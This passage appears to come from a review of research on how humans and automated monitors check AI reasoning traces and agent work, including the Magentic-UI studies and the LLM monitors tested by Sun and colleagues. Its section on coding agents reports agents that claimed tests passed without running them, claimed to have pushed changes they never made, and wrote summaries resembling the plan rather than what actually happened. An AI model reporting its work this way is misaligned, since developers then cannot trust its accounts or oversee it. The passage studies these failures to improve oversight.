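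False alarms also spread through the links. About 44% of them were on steps that had inherited a flag from an earlier one. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6. But the fact-checker treated a related, non-equivalent claim as a refutation, which led to flags on 18 steps in a row. Another run of flags in the same trace covered 98 steps. Chen and colleagues argue that such runs are a minor burden, since the reader can trace them back to one step and check that, but they did not measure how long this takes.

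ReasonDiag correctly flagged at least one error in each of the 13 test traces, so the results don't show how many flags an error-free trace would get. The annotators also counted mistakes that the model later corrected, so a correct flag may point to an error that no longer affects the answer.

### When the sources conflict or are missing

If the search finds conflicting sources or none at all, ReasonDiag flags the step as a factual error. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because they considered a missed error worse than an unnecessary check. A claim that nobody has published evidence for may still be true, but it appears in red just like a claim that sources contradict, so the reader has to open the step to tell which it is. Several people who tried the tool asked for clearer distinctions, for instance between missing and contradicting evidence.

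The rule would work badly for answers that depend on private records. If a tool with the same rule checked the grant application against the web, it could probably confirm the charity's registration number and the foundation's deadline. It would find nothing about the budget total, the overheads, the date the application arrived or the attached documents, so it would flag five of the eight leaves.

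One of the five is the overheads leaf, which really is wrong. But the officer would open it, read that the search found no source for the charity's budget, and see that the figures match the application. She might then dismiss a correct flag because its stated reason was wrong. After clearing several flags like this, she might also stop taking the flags seriously.

### Sixteen interviews and no comparison group

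After a short introduction to ReasonDiag, 16 people used it to judge whether the reasoning in two traces was correct, find the errors and explain them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the tool 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps users more than reading plain text, but none of the participants did the task with plain text. The paper also doesn't report how many of the participants' diagnoses were right.

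In two case studies, students used the tool to find flaws in a model's reasoning. A mathematics student checking a 97-step calculation selected the final answer, saw its red outline and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. A doctoral student examining an answer about which Yankees player had the most walks in 1977 noticed that a group of steps about candidates had no link to the final answer. The model had gathered facts about one player, Roy White, and then dropped him without finishing the comparison.

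This second case was a kind of omission, but unlike the missing safeguarding policy in the grant example, it was visible because the model left traces of the comparison it had started.

The student had used the tool on the mathematics trace first, and both cases were successes. Other participants struggled. One said that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that working out why a marked step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

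### Errors that the tree can hide

In all three tools, one model writes the reasoning, and a second model, which can make its own mistakes, then builds the tree. Felder and colleagues published an example of how ReTrace works that contains labels that could mislead a reader. In the example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she needs $5 more.

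ReTrace put the calculation of the three amounts under "define goal", in the phase about defining the problem. Someone looking for arithmetic mistakes might skip that block, although its summary mentions calculating. Later, the model redid its sums and reread the question, and both times confirmed its answer. ReTrace labelled both passages "correction", although its scheme has a separate label for re-examining earlier work. A reader who saw only the labels would think the model had found and fixed a mistake.

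ReTrace also requires each phase to consist of consecutive lines, so an early mistake and its later correction can end up in different blocks. Someone who opens only the first might reject a sound answer. Hippo, by contrast, can gather scattered passages on one topic, which makes them easier to compare but harder to read in their original order.

A missing link in ReasonDiag can hide how an error spreads. In earlier research, its method for finding premises identified 90% of them. If that rate held and each miss were independent, a five-link chain would be complete only 59% of the time. Otherwise, a reader tracing a wrong answer back to its source would reach a dead end or see no sign that the answer depended on the error.

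Felder and colleagues reduce the risk by linking every summary to the original lines. A reader who suspects a summary is wrong can check it, but other readers will leave the block closed.

Wang and colleagues had two people check the quality of 180 of their argument graphs. They found structural faults in only five, all of them too many connecting lines. But these were short arguments that a model had written as graphs from the start. Turning a long trace that often changes direction into a graph is probably harder.

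### Flags direct attention

ReasonDiag missed a fifth of the wrong steps on average, and in one trace it missed half. A reader who opens only the steps flagged in red will not see the errors it missed.

In Hippo's study, every participant responded to the nodes that prompted them for input, but participants rarely edited the tree elsewhere while it was growing. This suggests that the prompts directed much of their attention, although some may have left other nodes alone because they had no objection to them, as one participant said. The higher ratings for awareness of assumptions may therefore have come more from the prompts than from the tree itself.

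A judge could guard against missed errors by using part of her budget to check random unflagged steps, much like the mixed checks that Zhang and colleagues propose. If she found many errors there, she would know not to rely on the flags. Chen and colleagues didn't test this or compare their display with and without flags.

### Two experiments that counted mistakes

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) did count mistakes, in an experiment with a simpler display. Eighty people checked four AI solutions to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw an ordinary chain of thought. The other saw separate steps that each stated a goal, its premises and a partial result, and could click a step to highlight the others it depended on. The model wrote its reasoning in this form, so no second model had to restructure it.

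| | Ordinary reasoning | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Correct judgements | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |

People found the linked steps significantly easier and more useful. They judged the solutions slightly less accurately, but that difference was not statistically significant. Schröppel suggests that length offset the benefits, because repeating the context in each step made the solutions about three times as long. The two groups also saw differently worded solutions, so mistakes may have been easier to spot in one version than the other.

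Wang and colleagues' graph mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to reject wrong answers to word puzzles. Among the half of participants who scored higher on that trait, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 points. The other half showed no reliable difference. People who scored higher also tended to reject more right answers with the graph, so it may have worked partly by making them more suspicious.

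Schröppel's participants could see every step, so this experiment, like Wang and colleagues', doesn't show whether choosing what to open helps. To tell whether people missed an error because they didn't look at it or because they didn't recognise it, researchers would need to record whether each person opened the node with the error and what they concluded from it.

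## Reviewing the work of web-browsing agents: three studies at Microsoft

An AI agent may browse dozens of web pages while its user does something else, then return a one-line answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people check such answers in three small studies at Microsoft Research. The last tested the linked overview that made people more confident without making them much more accurate. Of all the experiments with people, these come closest to selective opening on a budget, because the records were too long to read comfortably, people chose which parts to open, and in the last study they had about five minutes per answer.

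### A record that folds up

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. It proposes a plan, which the user can edit, and asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. As it works, it writes a *trace* that lists each step of the plan with its actions below it, one per line. A second panel shows the browser and a series of screenshots, and clicking the icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot. If the user collapses a step, a short summary replaces its actions. When the agent finishes, it adds a final answer with a summary of what it did.

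A reader can therefore start from the final answer, then open the summary of each step, and then look at single actions and screenshots. But unlike a reasoning tree, which groups claims by what they support, the trace follows the order of the work, so a reader who doubts a number in the final answer has to work out which step produced it. The agent also writes the text at every level, so only the screenshots and the live browser give independent evidence of what happened.

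### What an aquarium pass saves

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, ran three tasks at the same time: adding a pizza to an online order, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year.

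Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten attempts at the recipe task and one of nine at the pizza task. These figures describe the person and the agent working together, because participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. They don't show how often such agents fail in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

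The most common problem in the aquarium task was the price for the five-year-old. In six attempts the agent could not find it and used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed. Suppose, with invented prices, that two adults pay $40 each, the five-year-old pays $30, the two-year-old gets in free and the passes cost $300. Four visits cost $440, so the passes save $140. If the agent guesses $20 for the five-year-old, it calculates a saving of $100. The arithmetic is still correct, and the answer looks just as plausible.

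Many participants focused on the final result, and several checked the trace only when something in the result looked unlikely. This saves time, but it can't catch an error that produces a believable number. One person noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Opening the details did not always help. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, but only two were in the cart. The browser would have shown the mistake, but the text at the lowest level of the trace repeated it.

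The three people who noticed the estimated price didn't reach the right answer. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and one person wanted to use the average, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so stricter marking could have made the results look worse.

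### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished trace:

- **Flowchart:** boxes for the main actions, connected in order.
- **Citation:** a paragraph that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer requires, followed by a list of assumptions that the agent made.

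Clicking a marked box, phrase or item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace stayed available beside them. The researchers wrote the summaries and highlighted the screenshots by hand, so the study tested the designs, not software that could produce the summaries and highlights.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers. Each design had three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

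| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a wrong answer correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Judged a right answer correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Times people consulted the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

People caught the most errors with the specification, but they also spent a third longer on it and went back to the full trace more often. They may have caught more because the checklist was better, or because it explained so little that they went to the evidence themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly suggest that separating the summary from the agent's process might make people think harder, which is also the principle behind cognitive forcing.

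An even bigger problem for the comparison is that each design was tested on different tasks. One wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offers classes before 7 a.m., which anyone who knows New York might doubt. One shown with the flowchart was a link to a version of the dog genome in the wrong database. Participants could also reply that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with the citation design, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The figures therefore can't show which design is best.

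Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them to do by hand. Their estimates averaged 7.1 to 7.7 minutes for the three designs, so checking the agent's answer took about as long as they thought doing the task would. Thinking aloud slowed them down, so ordinary users would probably be quicker. Still, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes, people have little reason to check an answer when checking takes as much effort as doing the task.

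### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The flowchart, which emphasized process the most, also had the lowest score on wrong answers.

A summary of the process lets a reader check whether the agent had a sensible plan. Agents often do, but they can still make mistakes in carrying it out. For the aquarium, a sensible plan is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A box labelled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent read the child's price on the official website or made it up.

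A process view can help when the plan is missing a step. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant caught an error by seeing that no step checked whether the reviewers had children. Judges otherwise find such omissions hard to notice, but this one was visible because the list of steps was short enough to compare with the question.

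Evidence could mislead people just as a good plan could. Four participants justified accepting an answer by pointing out that the display contained supporting evidence. Several did not look at every screenshot for items that had more than one, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

Participants often used the displayed process to find real errors, and some felt lost without it, so the researchers did not conclude that displays should hide it. One participant said that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, and that this was hard to see when the citation design reordered the steps. Participants also wanted an overview from which they could open details, which the third study provided.

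### Five minutes with a linked checklist

Twelve new participants, again employees of a large technology company, took part in the third study. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had the ordinary trace with its screenshots for every answer. For four of the answers, they also had the checklist and the list of assumptions, a short summary of the agent's path, and highlights in the text and screenshots. Clicking an item in the checklist scrolled to the relevant part of the trace and the matching screenshot. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, which fixed the main weakness of the second study.

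A timer turned red after five minutes, but nobody had to stop. Participants could also use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
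| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper doesn't give the counts of rejected answers, but they follow from its averages. By those counts, people caught no more errors with the checklist than without it. The gain of two correct judgements came entirely from two fewer false rejections.

The study was too small to show whether the checklist improves accuracy. Researchers would need about 1,700 independent judgements with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 72.9% and 77.1%, and this study had 48. The checklist could modestly help or harm accuracy. The time saved in rejecting wrong answers is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference.

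The change in confidence is somewhat better supported, though it rests on 11 accepted wrong answers with each display, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but with the checklist they were about equally confident either way. Sending only the low-confidence acceptances to a second reviewer would have caught some of the errors made with the ordinary trace, but would have worked poorly with the checklist.

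Many participants did the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so people would probably do this less in ordinary use. People who rely more on the display could find more errors with the checklist's links, or they could trust its ticks more.

### Green ticks for the agent's own claims

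Each requirement on the checklist had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The marks separated missing evidence from contradicting evidence, which ReasonDiag's red flags did not do. But the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so a requirement also got a green tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it.

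The checklist therefore restated the agent's account more neatly without independently checking it. If the aquarium agent had reported finding all the ticket prices, "find the price for each family member" would have had a green tick beside it, even though one price was a guess. Readers could click to see the highlighted evidence, but a tick gave them a reason not to. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, although they didn't test a version without them. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain.

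Some errors were also hard to find by following links. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held senior executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer has three. Someone could follow every link about the named person and find only true claims, but they would have to check the rest of the board to catch the error. In another task, the agent reported that no film met a list of conditions, when one did. A participant described the general difficulty: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

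The list of assumptions was more useful for telling people about things they might not have thought to ask about. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page. At the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to get the residents' price, it consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Its assumption about the family therefore depended on the layout of the web page. A line reading "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would let the family correct this in seconds, and two people in the second study did find errors through the assumptions. But a list can be incomplete, and some participants became suspicious when it contained few or no assumptions.

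A real product could not rely on researchers to fill in the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that automated judges could track whether the agent has met each requirement. A study of coding agents raises some concern about how strict such judges would be.

### What coding agents leave out of their reports

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes the developer a short message about what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the agents' logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agent doesn't write the log, which records each action, such as opening a file or running a command.

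On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its log. The researchers also gave the reports to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action each one implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. The model's lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover no more than 7% of its log. Even a claim like "I updated the imports in 12 files" would count as one action. Most readers don't need to know every file the agent opened, so which actions a report omits matters more than how many.

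Some reports left out the fact needed to check their claims. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log showed no such action. The agents may have believed these claims. A developer who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent ran the tests or only predicted that they would pass.

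Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the more an agent's actions diverged from its stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. A reader would get the false impression that the work had gone as intended.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers defined their measures. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log. The report then can't score as closer to the plan than to the log, so the sessions without divergence were bound to have the lowest scores. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove the built-in link, and the size of the drift remains uncertain.

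Their test of an automatic checker is the work most relevant to green ticks. When simple matching rules weren't enough to tell whether the log supported a claim, they used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge. They then checked 99 of its judgments by hand.

| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Human found support | 29 | 7 |
| Human found no support | 37 | 26 |

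Of the 63 claims for which the human found no support, the model accepted 37. The researchers picked the sample to include different kinds of verdict, so it doesn't show how often agents make unsupported claims. A stronger model might be stricter, but a checker like this one, filling in a checklist, would have ticked more than half of the unsupported claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking every claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would then appear with a note that the log contains no test run, so the developer would know which claim to open.

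### Software that picks the decisions to check

An interface could go further and tell the reader which of the agent's decisions deserve attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models do this for software projects. The models acted as monitors, looking for decisions that a user would want to confirm and for the evidence behind them. The researchers built three sets of 100 test cases:

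- **Missing requirements:** they deleted several requirements from a project's description, and the monitor had to find what the code did that the description no longer covered.
- **Silent changes:** they made five changes to a program that broke its documented behaviour but passed its existing tests, and the monitor had to find them.
- **User objections:** they took real sessions with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor saw everything up to that point and had to identify the decision behind the objection.

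They also built a tool that arranges the evidence before the monitor reads it. In a session log, for example, it groups each user request with the agent's actions and reply.

In the third set, the monitor had to name one decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence, much like a judge who can open only one branch. With the plain log, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 of the 100 sessions. With the tool, they did so in 37 to 61, and every model improved by between three and 12 sessions. Even the best monitors failed to cite correct evidence in about four in ten sessions, although their instructions stated that every session contained such a decision.

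In practice, many sessions contain nothing to flag, and a monitor shouldn't flag anything in those. For a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth flagging with 50 that didn't.

| Monitor, with the tool | Raised an alert when it should | Raised an alert when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |

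If ten of a developer's next 100 sessions contained such a decision, then at these rates GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts, five of them justified, and miss the other five decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss only one but raise about 85 alerts, which is little better than telling the developer to check every session.

Sun and colleagues also investigated why monitors failed, which the studies of human judges rarely did. In the first two sets, the monitor had a limited number of rounds to choose which files to open, so it could miss a problem by not opening the relevant file or by not recognising the problem in a file it had opened. The table covers three monitors using the tool.

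| Reason for the failure | Missing requirements | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never opened the file it needed | 9–12% | 6–9% |
| It opened the file, but the display left out the relevant lines | 10–15% | 14–24% |
| It had the evidence in view and still failed | 74–81% | 69–77% |

The tool had already ranked the files by how closely they matched the project's description, which made it easier to choose well. Human judges may also fail for different reasons than language models. But for these monitors, better navigation alone would have fixed only a minority of the failures. The most common mistake in this table is to open the right part and miss the problem, like the grants officer who opens costs and sees nothing wrong with the overheads.

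The researchers then built the monitor into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared single runs with and without it on five tasks. In one task, Codex without the monitor recommended a classifier that scored about three percentage points higher than the existing one. With the monitor, it found that some of the new training examples came from the data used for scoring, which can inflate a score, so it kept the existing classifier. In another task, Codex had to choose between a setting that was right more often and one that found more of the target cases. Without the monitor, it chose the first and explained its assumption afterwards. With the monitor, it asked the user, who also preferred the first.

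These five cases show what a monitor could contribute, but not how often it would help. The researchers chose the tasks because they contained known problems, and in the version with the monitor, Codex also received instructions on what to review and when. The researchers didn't test whether people made better decisions after receiving the monitors' findings.

The test set of user objections also leaves out any decision that no user noticed and complained about. If a user never found out that an agent had guessed a price, the guess would not be in the set, so a monitor could score well without being good at finding the errors that people miss.
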